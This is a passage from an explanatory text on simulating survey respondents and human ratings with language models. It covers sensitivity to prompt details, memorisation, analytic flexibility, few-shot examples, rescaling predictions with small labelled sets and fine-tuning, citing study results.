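Reversing the order moved 8.8% of the simulated population to a different combination of answers, so the model's probabilities were inconsistent with one another. This check requires no human data, but agreement between the two orders would not prove that either is right. Wu and Xiao selected the questions themselves and used a single model, so their study does not show how common such errors are.

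One remedy is to train models on complete questionnaires from real respondents. In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), models trained this way reproduced the relations between answers better than models trained on separate questions, but usually matched the distribution of answers to each question less well.

### Sensitivity to irrelevant details

A model computes its probabilities from the exact text of the prompt, so details that carry no information about the respondent can change the answer. To test this with GPT-3.5, Shor and colleagues put the facts about 200 survey respondents in 100 random orders and calculated support for the 30 policies each time.

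The gap between the highest and lowest estimates was at least 5.9 points for every policy and more than 10 points for 13 of them. Simulated support varied most, from 21% to 41%, for allowing abortion only in cases such as rape, incest or danger to the mother's life. Each gap is between the two most extreme of 100 results, so it overstates the effect of a typical reordering. The standard deviation across orders was about 2 points for most policies and 4 for the most unstable one.

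A 2-point error is about as large as the sampling error in a real poll of 600 people. Averaging over many orderings reduces this error, but the average can still be wrong.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the size of the effect may differ in current ones. Jev's answers about debt show that sensitivity to order persists. Models can also react too little to changes in wording that matter, as they did in Schröder and colleagues' moral scenarios.

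### Memorised studies

Published results in the training text can make a model look better at prediction than it is, and the model may keep reproducing those results after public opinion has changed.

Asking a model to recite a result is a weak test of memorisation. Doudkin instead used the raw data of a US survey on life events to calculate results for three narrow demographic groups. Only the national results had been public. Two models simulated 500 answers for each group, both as choices and as probabilities. The better of the two methods missed the group's true figures by 7.7 points on average. Using the published national figures for every group gave an error of 7.0 points, so a program that repeated a memorised national table would have been slightly more accurate.

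That result is consistent with memorisation, but narrow groups may also be harder to predict. In a follow-up with 30 more groups, the models partly predicted how groups differ. For the typical answer option, predicted and actual differences correlated at 0.79 for one model and 0.86 for the other, although the overall level of the predictions was off by about 4.5 points. Doudkin had chosen groups that differed widely, which raises such correlations.

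Wu and Xiao removed the survey's name and question codes from their prompts to test whether Jev relied on them, and its predictions about savings and debt remained useful. But the questions themselves were still recognisable, so the test rules out only the most obvious cue. The best evidence that memorisation is not the whole explanation is still GPT-4's accuracy on unpublished experiments in the *Nature* study.

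### Analytic flexibility

Anyone who creates a silicon sample has to choose a model, a temperature, the facts in each profile and the layout of the questions. Many combinations are defensible but give different results, so a researcher's choices can determine the result, whether or not the researcher intends it. This problem is called *analytic flexibility*.

In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Jamie Cummins measured how much these choices matter. The study used 85 people who had completed two psychological scales, one measuring how far they believed that people get what they deserve and the other comparing their gut feelings towards African-Americans and European-Americans. Cummins simulated these people in 252 ways, combining nine models at different temperature or reasoning settings with three amounts of demographic information and three ways of presenting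 the questions.

Among the real participants, the two scales correlated at 0.26. Across the usable simulations, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. Depending on the simulation, a researcher could have reported that people who believe in a just world have a stronger preference for one group, a stronger preference for the other, or no preference. Small changes to the simulation were enough to change the result. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5 with full demographic information and one question per prompt, where only the temperature differs.

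| Temperature | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the scales | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.24 | −0.18 | 0.26 |

The simulated correlations averaged 0.21, close to the human figure, which is itself imprecise because it comes from only 85 people. When Cummins repeatedly split the real participants into two halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The simulations had a typical error of 0.26, so a simulated sample was about as informative as a survey of another 40 people. But by changing the settings, a researcher could choose from a far wider range of results than a survey of one group of people would provide. The results at temperature 0 covered the same range, so random variation in the models' output doesn't explain it.

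No setting was best for everything, and newer models were no better than older ones. Simulations that ranked participants more accurately on belief in a just world tended to have larger errors in the correlation between the two psychological scales. GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5 performed best when Cummins reran Argyle and colleagues' analysis of political survey data, but with full demographic information it was among the weaker options for the psychological scales.

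Using human data to choose a simulation's settings helps only if there is enough data. Cummins picked the best settings on one half of the participants and tested them on the other half. In the psychological study, the chosen simulation gave a correlation within 0.003 of the human one in the first half. In the second half, it gave −0.02, while the human correlation was 0.36. In the political data, which had 500 respondents, the match with the human pattern fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

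Researchers' choices can change a model's score even after it has produced its output. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė calculated Jev's overall score in two ways from the same stored probabilities. Rounding the average answer gave 0.68, which would rank 27th among the 47 text-generating models. Taking the most probable answer gave 0.79, which would rank 5th. Researchers can limit this freedom by fixing the settings and the measure of success before they see any results. They can also report results for every reasonable setting to show how much the choice matters.

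### Repeatable answers that are wrong

One way to check a silicon sample is to create it again and see whether the results hold. Steffen Jahn, Tobias Klinke, Daniel Guhl and Maja Murr did this with a survey about plant-based meat alternatives. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a German research centre's blog, summarises their results. The researchers repeated the survey in three weekly waves, with three samples of real people and 21 synthetic datasets produced with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The data covered 123 variables and 11,648 real and simulated respondents.

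The team compared three ways of generating respondents. The batch method produced many respondents from one prompt, the sequential method generated them one after another, and the persona method created a diverse set of personas and then expanded it into a larger sample. On a measure of how often results held from one wave to the next, the batch method scored 0.59, the sequential method 0.75 and the persona method 0.86. The human samples scored 0.87, so the persona method was almost as repeatable as a survey of real people.

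Agreement with the human answers averaged below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions, and the more elaborate methods improved it much less than they improved repeatability. Repetition reveals random variation, but only a comparison with human labels can detect an error that is the same every time, such as a product rating that is always a point too high.

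## Putting human examples and summary statistics in the prompt

Researchers can use human labels to find a model's errors, and they can also put a few in the prompt as examples for the model to use when it predicts a new label. A prompt with such examples is called a *few-shot prompt*, and one without them is a *zero-shot prompt*. The examples don't change the model itself, so they affect only its answers to prompts that contain them.

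*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt that worked well for predicting how concrete people find a word, from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete). The prompt gives "essentialness", "although" and "hope" as examples of a 1, and "bat", "frangipane" and "blackbird" as examples of a 5. Without examples to show what the ends of the scale mean, the model may give only ratings between 2 and 4. Conde and colleagues add that the only way to find out whether examples help is to compare the ratings produced with and without them to human ratings.

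### What a few answers can teach

A rating has four parts:

rating = overall level + person's habit + item's appeal + noise.

The overall level is the average rating across people and items. A person's habit is how far they tend to rate above or below that level, and an item's appeal is how far its average rating is from it. If five films in the prompt have average ratings between 3.5 and 4.5, the model can infer that films are seldom rated near the bottom of the scale. If one viewer gave all five a 2, it can infer that this viewer is harsh. Neither fact shows whether people will like a sixth film. To predict that, the model needs a description of the film and general knowledge of people's tastes. The examples help with this prediction only if they resemble the sixth film or show what raters reward, such as a fast plot.

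Examples should therefore improve the level and spread of predictions more reliably than their ranking. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found roughly this pattern in a survey from May 2020, in which 1,466 South Koreans rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19. A model predicted the ratings of 1,392 respondents from their profiles, with or without the data of five other respondents picked at random. Each respondent's score was their average rating of the true claims minus their average rating of the false ones. The table compares the predicted and actual scores, using Wasserstein distance for the distributions.

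| Prompt | Distance from human distribution | Individual-level correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All claims at once, no examples | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| All claims at once, five respondents | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| One claim at a time, no examples | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| One claim at a time, five respondents | 0.41 | 0.27 |

When the model rated all the claims at once, the examples removed about two thirds of the error in the distribution. The average rating of the false claims rose from 1.77 to 2.06, close to the human average of 2.04. But the examples did little for the individual-level correlation, which improved much more when the model rated one claim at a time. With the one-claim prompt, adding examples made the simulated relationships between the score and respondents' characteristics less similar to the human ones, and the match fell from 0.80 to 0.61, where 1 is perfect. Examples from five people may be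 enough to show the usual level of answers but too few to show how answers depend on age or politics.

The five respondents had rated the same 36 claims, so their ratings contained information about the claims as well as the scale. The experiment is therefore most relevant when a few people have already answered a question and the goal is to predict other people's answers. It is less relevant to questions that nobody has answered yet. It also used one survey and a single draw of respondents.

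Examples can also help a model predict answers that it would otherwise give too rarely. *TransMode-LLM* (2026) predicted which means of transport people chose in a US travel survey. Examples mainly improved predictions of the less common choices and had less effect on overall accuracy. The gap between overall accuracy and a score that weights every means of transport equally shrank by up to 71%.

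### Ratings of dialogue

Examples sometimes also improve how a model ranks the items it rates. Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, had 38 people rate replies in a simulated contract negotiation, with one reply by a human author and one by a language model at each of 23 points in the dialogue. Gemini 2.0 Flash then rated the same replies. For overall quality, its ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.519 without examples, about 0.55 with three examples, 0.629 with the first six turns of the dialogue as examples, and 0.659 with six random examples.

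The same six random examples lowered the correlation for another rating, how well a reply used the background information, from 0.478 to 0.211. Ratings of overall quality improved only for replies written by a language model, where the correlation rose from about zero to 0.659. For human-written replies, it fell from 0.632 to 0.516. With only 46 replies, these correlations are imprecise, and the 0.03 advantage of random examples over the first six turns could easily be chance. A larger comparison, covering 29 rating tasks, found that examples had almost no effect.

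### Learning one person's habits

A prompt for predicting one person's ratings can use that person's own judgements as examples. Digital twins also use a person's earlier answers, but a few-shot prompt uses earlier judgements of the same kind of item, such as the person's film reviews to predict their rating of another film.

Ryu and Yanaka (2025), in *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews*, gave eight models descriptions of five films, recipes or books that a user had rated, and asked them to predict the user's rating of another. One prompt included the descriptions and the user's scores, and the other added the user's written reviews. Adding the reviews improved the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gain was for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, whose correlation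 on films rose from 0.341 to 0.488.

Two further tests indicate that the models used the content of the reviews. When Ryu and Yanaka paired the scores with reviews by other people, the two models they tested made worse predictions. A person's own reviews still helped when the five films were unlike the new one, so they must convey more about that person's taste than a liking for one kind of film.

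The scores alone were of little use. On the films' ten-point scale, o3's root-mean-square error was 2.35 points with past scores alone and 2.05 with reviews. Simply predicting the average of each user's five past ratings gave an error of 2.24, lower than o3's with scores alone. For books and recipes, which most users rated near the top of the scale, predicting the user's average gave a smaller error than any of the models, even when they had reviews.

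Ryu and Yanaka also told the models to write a review in the user's style before giving a rating. Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, then used more of the scale instead of giving mostly sixes and sevens. Its correlation for films rose from 0.239 to 0.274, but its error also rose, from 2.38 to 2.47. The distribution of o3's ratings hardly changed across prompt formats, and its correlation stayed at about 0.49 when it wrote a review first. So o3's large gain from past reviews seems to come from ordering the films better rather than using the scale differently.

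#### Reasons and behavioural logs

Written reviews contain reasons, and *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, SIGDIAL 2026) directly tested how much reasons help. Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies for harmlessness or helpfulness, choosing one reply or "neutral" for each pair. The software logged their clicks and the time they spent on each part, and they later explained their decisions aloud while watching a replay of their work. Four models then predicted each annotator's other judgements from one, two, four or eight examples. The table shows the share of correct predictions, averaged over models and numbers of examples.

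| Information in the examples | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Judgements | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Judgements and reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Judgements and behavioural logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Judgements, reasons and logs | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Adding annotators' reasons to their judgements raised accuracy by 1.6 to 3.6 points, while adding behavioural logs lowered it whether or not the prompt contained reasons. The click logs show how long someone looked at a reply but not what they thought of it, so they may mostly add noise to the prompt. Annotators took about five times as long to provide reasons as to provide logs. The best combination, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and reasons, was more accurate than the prompt without examples by 9.9 points for harmlessness and 5.8 for helpfulness.

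Examples from a different annotator helped far less, so the models learned something about the individual. But they did no better than a rule that always predicts an annotator's most common answer. When annotators disagreed with the group's consensus, the models predicted their exact answer about 36% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among three options. The models may therefore have learned mainly how often each person chooses "neutral". That frequency is stable, with a correlation of 0.73 between the two tasks, and a researcher can measure it by counting the person's answers.

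### Summary statistics

A researcher who has more human labels than fit comfortably in a prompt can include summary statistics instead. The mean gives the typical rating, the standard deviation gives the spread, and a histogram shows the shape of the distribution, such as a cluster at the top of the scale. Statistics from hundreds of ratings are much more reliable than a handful of examples, but they don't show how a new item differs from the old ones.

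The prompt also has to specify what a standard deviation describes. Individual customers' ratings vary more than products' average ratings, so a model that confuses the two spreads will predict the wrong distribution.

Few experiments add a mean, a standard deviation or a histogram to an otherwise unchanged prompt, so there is little evidence on which of them helps. Ryu and Yanaka ran a similar test, in which two small models first summarised a user's most common positive and negative scores. The summary did not consistently help, perhaps because it only repeated information already in the five examples.

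The evidence is better for including results on related questions in the prompt. Simmons and Savinov (2024), in *Assessing Generalization for Subpopulation Representative Modeling via In-Context Learning*, used ratings from the American National Election Studies, in which people rate how warmly they feel towards 11 groups, such as liberals or Christians, on a scale from 0 to 100. They divided 4,397 respondents into 220 demographic groups and calculated each group's average ratings. They then gave GPT-3.5 a table with some of a demographic group's averages filled in and asked it to complete the rest. Its error on the missing averages tended to shrink as more of the table was filled in. Including complete tables from other demographic groups also helped.

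Averages of this kind give the model a group's views on related issues, which are more relevant to the new question than a general mean. As the number of known averages grew, the error kept falling for non-Hispanic White respondents but eventually rose for non-Hispanic Black respondents. Simmons and Savinov suspect that random selection put minority groups at a disadvantage in the experiment with tables from other groups, because about three quarters of respondents were non-Hispanic White, so the examples resembled them more often. The groups were also small, averaging about 20 people, so some of the averages in the prompts were noisy. Models newer than GPT-3.5 may use such tables better.

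### Choosing prompts by how well they fit human data

Human answers can also improve a prompt without appearing in it. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, write a set of candidate prompts, run them all, and use human data to decide how much weight each one gets. Their main example is a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other also gets a 20-shekel bonus.

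Someone who doesn't think about the other player requests 20. Someone who expects the other player to request 20 requests 19, and someone who expects 19 requests 18. Economists call these players level 0, level 1, level 2 and so on. In an earlier experiment, 62% of 108 students requested 17 or 18. Without special instructions, GPT-4o requested 19 in 87% of runs.

Manning and Horton wrote ten prompts, most of which described a different mix of reasoning levels, and ran each 100 times. They then looked for the weights w that brought the combined simulation as close as possible to the students' choices:

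P ≈ w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + w₁₀P₁₀.

P is the distribution of the students' choices, and P₁ to P₁₀ are the distributions from the ten prompts. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1. A prompt for players who vary between levels 1 and 3 received 47% of the weight, and one for levels 0 to 5 received 34%. Because the simulated players follow different instructions, their choices vary much more than those of a model given a single prompt.

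The weighted prompts reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the simulated choices and the students' choices from 2.7 to 0.3. This measure is 0 for a perfect match and grows as the simulation gives less probability to the choices people make. But a good fit to the data that determined the weights proves little, as Manning and Horton showed with ten prompts, each an instruction to always pick one particular number. With the right weights, these prompts fitted the students' choices perfectly.

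The same weights were then tested on two variants of the game with different payoffs, in which students had played differently. The prompts about reasoning levels reduced the divergence from 0.93 to 0.15 in one variant and from 0.95 to 0.28 in the other. The prompts with fixed numbers did worse in both variants than GPT-4o without instructions. Prompts based on historical figures also failed, although the fitting procedure had given 89% of the weight to Julius Caesar.

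Manning and Horton then fixed the prompts and weights and predicted the results of four new games before 955 people played them online. The prediction error was 53% to 73% lower than that of GPT-4o without instructions. Finally, they drew 1,500 games at random from a computer-generated family of 883,320 and had 4,500 people play one game each. In the average game, the weighted prompts gave the choices people made 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o without instructions did, and 1.38 and 1.48 times as much as two standard predictions from economic theory.

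Since the 1,500 games were a random sample, the average result should hold for the whole family of games. It does not extend to other kinds of question, and three players per game are too few to show how accurate the prediction was for any single game. The method also depends on having a theory of why people make the choices they do. Economists had studied reasoning levels in such games for years, but a company predicting shampoo ratings may have no comparable theory to base its prompts on.

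### How many examples, and which ones

Most of the evidence covers one to ten examples. Ryu and Yanaka found that even one past review helped. In He and colleagues' study, accuracy levelled off after four examples, and Lu and colleagues got better results for overall quality with six than with three. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested five, seven and ten examples for rating short stories, and the best configuration used seven. Four to eight is a reasonable starting point, and a researcher with 100 human labels can use the rest to check the predictions.

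Deliberately chosen examples tend to work better than random ones. *Towards Locally Deployable Fine-Tuned Causal Large Language Models for Mode Choice Behaviour* (2025) tested several small models on predicting travel choices. On a Swiss dataset, the best model's average score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.542 without examples, 0.574 with random examples and 0.619 with targeted ones. Random examples often made the results less stable, because the results depended heavily on which travellers were in the prompt. Ryu and Yanaka's models also did better when the past films resembled the new one.

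If the similar examples all have high ratings, though, the model may treat high ratings as normal. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) lists the balance of answers among the examples as one of the factors that affect accuracy. Conde and colleagues' prompt balances its examples by showing three words from each end of the scale, which explains the scale well but doesn't show how common each rating is. For a realistic distribution, the examples should be in proportion to how often people give each answer, or the prompt should state the proportions. The short-story study grouped its rated stories by score and took examples from different groups so that the prompt covered the range.

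None of these experiments isolates the effect of example order. Reordering the facts in a profile can shift a model's estimates by several points, so it is safer to run the prompt with the examples in several orders and average the results. When a prompt contains a whole list of words to rate, Conde and colleagues suggest comparing the ratings from two orders of the list. If they correlate below 0.96, the ratings probably influence one another, and each word should have its own prompt.

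### Noisy examples and leaked answers

A few examples are easy to trust too much. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the mean of five has a standard error of 1/√5, or 0.45 points. Suppose the model's own guess at the average is typically wrong by 0.3 points. Replacing that guess with the mean of five ratings would make the prediction worse, and improving on it would take at least 12 ratings. Five ratings give an even less reliable estimate of the spread. If ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of a sample of five falls between about 0.35 and 1.67 in 95% of samples.

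Five ratings reveal little about the range of ratings a person gives. In Ryu and Yanaka's data, the user's new rating fell outside the range of the five ratings in the prompt for 183 of the 702 films. A model that treated the lowest and highest examples as limits would have been wrong about all 183. If the prompt gives the number of raters behind each average, the model can give less weight to noisy averages, though it may not do so correctly.

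A more serious mistake is to test the model on a question whose answer was in the prompt. This mistake, called *leakage*, makes copying look like prediction. Lu and colleagues took their examples from the same dialogue they used to measure accuracy. Any reply used both as an example and as a test case would have inflated the correlation, and taking the examples from a separate dialogue would have ruled this out. Summary statistics can leak as well. If a group's average in the prompt includes the people whose answers the model has to predict, it reveals some information about those answers.

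To prevent leakage, researchers should set aside test data before they write the prompt, and the test data should be new in the same way as the cases they want to predict. To predict ratings of new products, they need to hold out whole products. If they hold out only some of the people who rated each product, the product's average will still be in the prompt. Manning and Horton's fixed-number prompts failed on a different game, but they would have passed a test on a random half of the students, because both halves had played the same game.

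Even a test on separate items can be too easy if those items resemble the examples. The short-story study took its examples from a fifth of a set of 97 rated stories and tested on the rest. The final combination of models and prompts reached a correlation of 0.644 with the human ratings, though the researchers had chosen it using the same test stories. They then applied it to 60 pairs of new stories by more advanced models, with one story in each pair by a reasoning model and the other by a non-reasoning model. It chose the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs, while human readers gave those stories 55.2% of their votes. In the 20 pairs that compared two DeepSeek models, it chose the reasoning model's story 95% of the time, but readers gave those stories only 42.9% of their votes.

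## Adjusting the model with a small labelled set

A prompt has room for only a few human labels, and a model may use them poorly. Researchers can also use the labels outside the prompt, either to correct the model's predictions afterwards or to retrain the model. Both methods start from a *labelled set*, a small collection of cases with both human labels and model predictions. *Rescaling*, which takes fewer resources than retraining, uses the labelled set to learn a rule that converts model predictions into values closer to the human ones. It leaves the model unchanged, so it works even with commercial models that customers can only query.

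### Fitting a straight line

The simplest rule is a straight line:

human rating ≈ a + b × model prediction.

The number b stretches or shrinks the differences between predictions, and a moves all of them up or down. The usual way to choose the two numbers is least squares, which makes the sum of the squared errors on the labelled set as small as possible:

b = Cov(prediction, human rating) / Var(prediction)

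a = average human rating − b × average prediction.

Suppose a company has human ratings of five products, on a scale from 1 to 5, and wants to predict the ratings of others.

| Product | Model prediction | Human mean | Rescaled prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| B | 3.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| C | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| D | 4.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| E | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

The covariance is 0.16 and the variance of the predictions is 0.08, so b is 2. The predictions average 3.8 and the human ratings 2.8, so a is 2.8 − 2 × 3.8 = −4.8. Rescaling cuts the mean absolute error from 1.0 to 0.32. A prediction of 3.9 for a new product would become 3.0.

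Rescaling does not change the order of the products, because a straight line never moves a lower prediction above a higher one when b is positive. People like A slightly better than B, and C better than D, but the original and rescaled predictions have both pairs the wrong way round. The correlation with the human ratings stays at 0.83.

The line also restores only part of the spread in the human ratings. With least squares, the standard deviation of the rescaled predictions equals the human one multiplied by the correlation, or 83% of it here. This minimises squared error because imperfect predictions are more accurate on average when they are pulled toward the mean. If the model's predictions had no correlation with the human ratings, b would be 0 and every product would get the human average. A researcher who needs a realistic spread can set b to the human standard deviation divided by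 the model's original one, about 2.4 in this example, and accept slightly larger errors.

Five products are enough to estimate the level roughly, but not the slope b, whose 95% confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 4.4. With so few labels, it can be safer to leave b at 1 and subtract only the average error. In the example, this reduces the mean absolute error to 0.44.

### Converting one label into another

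The same idea works for categories. In *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested it on 29 tasks in which models judge texts, such as rating the fluency of a summary or the seriousness of a medical question. They used the human labels either to put an example of each category in the prompt or to learn a linear mapping, which took at most 100 labelled items.

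For categories, this mapping is a table that replaces each label the model gives with the label people most often gave to the same items, so unlike a straight line, it can change the order. On one of the medical tasks, the models tended to answer "non-serious" where a nurse had answered "not medical". Converting "non-serious" to "not medical" raised agreement with the nurse from 6–11% to 68–80%, depending on the model.

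The mapping raised agreement by an average of 142% across all the tasks and three models. Putting examples in the prompt changed agreement by +0.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet, +1.1% for Mixtral 8x7B and −1.4% for Llama 3 70B.

The 142% comes mostly from two tasks, the medical one and the fluency of summaries, where the models started with almost no agreement. Without them, the average gain is just under 30%, and for Claude the median task gained about 7%. That is still far more than the examples achieved.

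After the mapping, the three models agreed with people on fluency 79.7%, 79.7% and 80.2% of the time. One would expect such similar figures if the table converted nearly every label into the most common human one. The converted labels would then often match people's, but they would no longer distinguish a fluent summary from a clumsy one.

### Rescaling whole distributions

Surveys usually call for a distribution of answers. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) tested whether rescaling brings predicted distributions closer to those of real social groups. They used 15 models and 92 questions from three surveys: the Wellcome Global Monitor, on attitudes to science and health worldwide; OpinionQA, a set of US opinion questions; and the World Values Survey. Splitting the human answers by region, income, politics and other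 characteristics produced 4,500 distributions.

The models either stated a distribution, gave a single answer five times, or gave single answers to five paraphrases of the prompt. For each combination of survey, model, answering method and type of prompt, the team fitted a regression that estimates the share of people who chose an answer from the share the model predicted. Each answer option to a question, such as the paper's example about how much people trust doctors and nurses, supplies one pair of predicted and human shares.

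| Answer | Predicted share | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| A lot | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Some | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Not much | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Not at all | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The team fitted the regressions on 80% of the questions and tested them on held-out questions. After the conversion, they divided the new shares by their sum so that the total was again 1.

The regression can make a distribution flatter or more peaked, but it cannot identify which answers the model underestimates. In the example, the model predicts the same share for "some" and "not much", so the regression gives both the same new share, although five times as many people chose "some" as "not much".

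Kambhatla and colleagues used Wasserstein distance to score how closely the models' distributions matched the human ones, from 0 to 100. Rescaling raised the score by an average of 16.3 points. It helped in 94.8% of the combinations and lowered the score by an average of 4.1 points in the rest. Most of the gain came from correcting the results of poor ways of asking. For the strongest model from each of five developers, prompted without demographic facts, the average score rose from 64.0 to 84.6 when the distribution came from repeated single answers. It rose only from 80.1 to 85.1 when the models stated the distribution themselves.

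Part of the gain may not come from the models' predictions. On the World Values Survey, the stated distributions of Claude 3.5, Llama 3.2 and Mistral Large initially scored 77.1, 66.0 and 74.3 for people with high incomes. After rescaling, all three scored 82.2. They also had identical scores for middle incomes (80.2) and low incomes (82.4). This would happen if the regression returned the same number whatever the model had predicted, which would give every answer an equal share. Equal shares, which can be produced without a language model, can easily score higher than an overconfident prediction.

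#### Groups that lost accuracy

Each regression covered all social groups, so it applied the same correction to groups with very different errors. The table gives average scores for the same five models on the Wellcome survey, using stated distributions.

| Region | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Africa | 74.4 | 85.9 |
| South America | 73.3 | 83.9 |
| Northern Europe | 86.2 | 84.1 |
| Central Asia | 84.7 | 82.5 |
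| Australia and New Zealand | 85.6 | 82.6 |

Rescaling mainly helped regions that the models had predicted badly and harmed some that they had predicted well. The losses could be large for individual models, as when Llama 3.2's score for Australia and New Zealand fell from 94.7 to 83.5. Few of the differences for single groups were statistically significant, because each group had only four to six test cases. Kambhatla and colleagues suggest that a separate regression for each group might avoid the harm, but they did not test this, and it would take more labels.

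#### What one to ten examples means

The regressions usually stopped improving after one to ten examples. Each example is the complete distribution of one group's answers to one question, which can summarise the answers of hundreds of people. A researcher may therefore need survey results for only a few questions, but this doesn't mean that ten respondents are enough.

With five examples instead of the full training data, the worst-affected group lost 2.4 points, and no group's loss was statistically significant. If the regressions mostly flatten distributions, they have little to learn, which may be why five examples were enough.

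### Using more than one number per item

If two chatbot replies get the same predicted rating, a straight line gives them the same corrected rating, even if people consistently prefer the longer one. *Bridge*, a statistical method from Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, can take such features into account. It assumes that each reply has a hidden score, z_human, on which people's ratings depend, and that the model's own score is a distorted version of it:

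z_model = β × z_human + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

The x's are features of the reply, such as its length. Each γ measures how far a feature pushes the model's ratings away from people's, and β allows for a difference in spread. On a five-point scale, four cut-offs c₁ to c₄ turn the hidden score into probabilities for the ratings:

P(human rating is k or lower) = 1 / (1 + exp(z_human − c_k)), for k from 1 to 4.

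Nobody can observe z_human, so the researcher works backwards from the model:

1. Obtain the model's probability for each rating, either from its token probabilities or by asking it many times.
2. Find the z_model that best reproduces those probabilities.
3. Solve the first equation for z_human, and choose the β, γ's and cut-offs that make the actual human ratings most probable.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six models on five-point human ratings of 2,780 replies and on 5,000 human choices between pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous chatbots. They fitted it to between 20 and 320 human labels, leaving out the features because small samples can't support many of them. Bridge predicted human judgements better than the models' raw probabilities did. It matched an ordinary logistic regression on the pairs and beat it on the five-point ratings,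 probably because treating ratings as ordered steps along one scale leaves less to estimate.

The team then added the features to find out where models and people differ. All six models gave longer replies lower ratings than people did. For GPT-4.1, the γ for length was −0.39 on the five-point ratings. If β is 1 and two replies have the same model score, the one that is a standard deviation longer has about 48% higher odds of a human rating above any given step. This contradicts earlier work, which found that models favoured long replies. Maia Polo and colleagues say this is because they compared single replies, whereas the earlier work compared whole systems.

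The estimated corrections can be misleading if the assumed equation leaves out a feature that matters or if people's ratings don't follow its shape. Each γ describes an association, so lengthening a reply would not necessarily raise its human rating.

#### Many model answers, one human answer

Most surveys record one answer per person to each question, but a researcher can ask a model the same question any number of times. In *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, a GERAD working paper, Jiang and Liu (2026) train a small neural network that takes all of the model's answers as separate inputs, along with a numerical summary of the question's text. Averaging the answers first would hide whether they agree or split between the ends of the scale, and people may respond differently to questions that split the model's answers.

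The inputs for question averages were the answers of 50 respondents simulated by GPT-4o. The inputs for one person's answer were the person's profile and one answer from each of eight models. The table gives the mean absolute error on OpinionQA, in points on a five-point scale.

| Input to the correction | Question averages | One person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without correction | 0.621 | 0.890 |
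| Network without model answers | 0.468 | 0.685 |
| Network with one model answer | 0.443 | 0.691 |
| Network with the average model answer | 0.355 | 0.702 |
| Network with all model answers | 0.305 | 0.653 |

The model's answers were valuable for question averages, and keeping them separate helped. For individuals, most of the improvement came from the human data. A network that received no model answers already had a much lower error than GPT-4o, and adding the eight models' answers reduced it only a little further.

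The test on individual answers was also easier than it looks, because Jiang and Liu split the data at random by person and question. The network had therefore usually trained on other people's answers to the question it was predicting. For the averages, they held out whole questions, which better tests performance on new questions, but they trained on the other 80%, or about 308 questions with known human averages. The method works with a single answer per person, but it has not been shown to work with a small labelled set.

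Adding more model answers sometimes increased the error. When Jiang and Liu gave the network 400 answers from eight models, the error on the OpinionQA averages rose from 0.305 to 0.409. They prove that the full set of answers is never less informative than a summary of it, but the proof concerns the best possible predictor. A real network learns from limited data and can fit noise in the extra inputs.

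### Fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning* continues the model's training on human answers. The researcher writes prompts in the usual form and supplies each person's real answer as the correct continuation. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make those answers more probable. This restores some of the spread that model predictions lack, and it can also change how the model ranks items. A version called LoRA requires less computation because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional ones.

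#### Thirty people

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, tested fine-tuning on a sample the size of a small pilot study. The data came from an experiment in which 929 US adults played robbers choosing between two beaches with treasure. A queen announced, truthfully or not, where she had installed new security. Participants estimated the chances that it was at the first beach, the second or both, then chose to rob one beach or give up. The experiment had eight versions, which differed in the announcement and in how much the queen valued each treasure. The data had not been published, so the model could not have memorised them.

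The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a quarter of the participants from one, four or all eight versions. They drew these participants at random or as equally from each ethnic group as the data allowed. The table shows how many different combinations of beliefs each simulation produced, and how many of the 13 statistically significant coefficients in the original analysis were also significant, with the same sign, in the simulated data.

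| Data | Combinations of beliefs | Human results reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| People | 340 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning | 19 | 2 |
| About 30 people, random | 374 | 0 |
| About 30 people, balanced | 244 | 5 |
| About 115 people, random | 291 | 9 |
| About 115 people, balanced | 278 | 10 |
| About 230 people, random | 308 | 7 |
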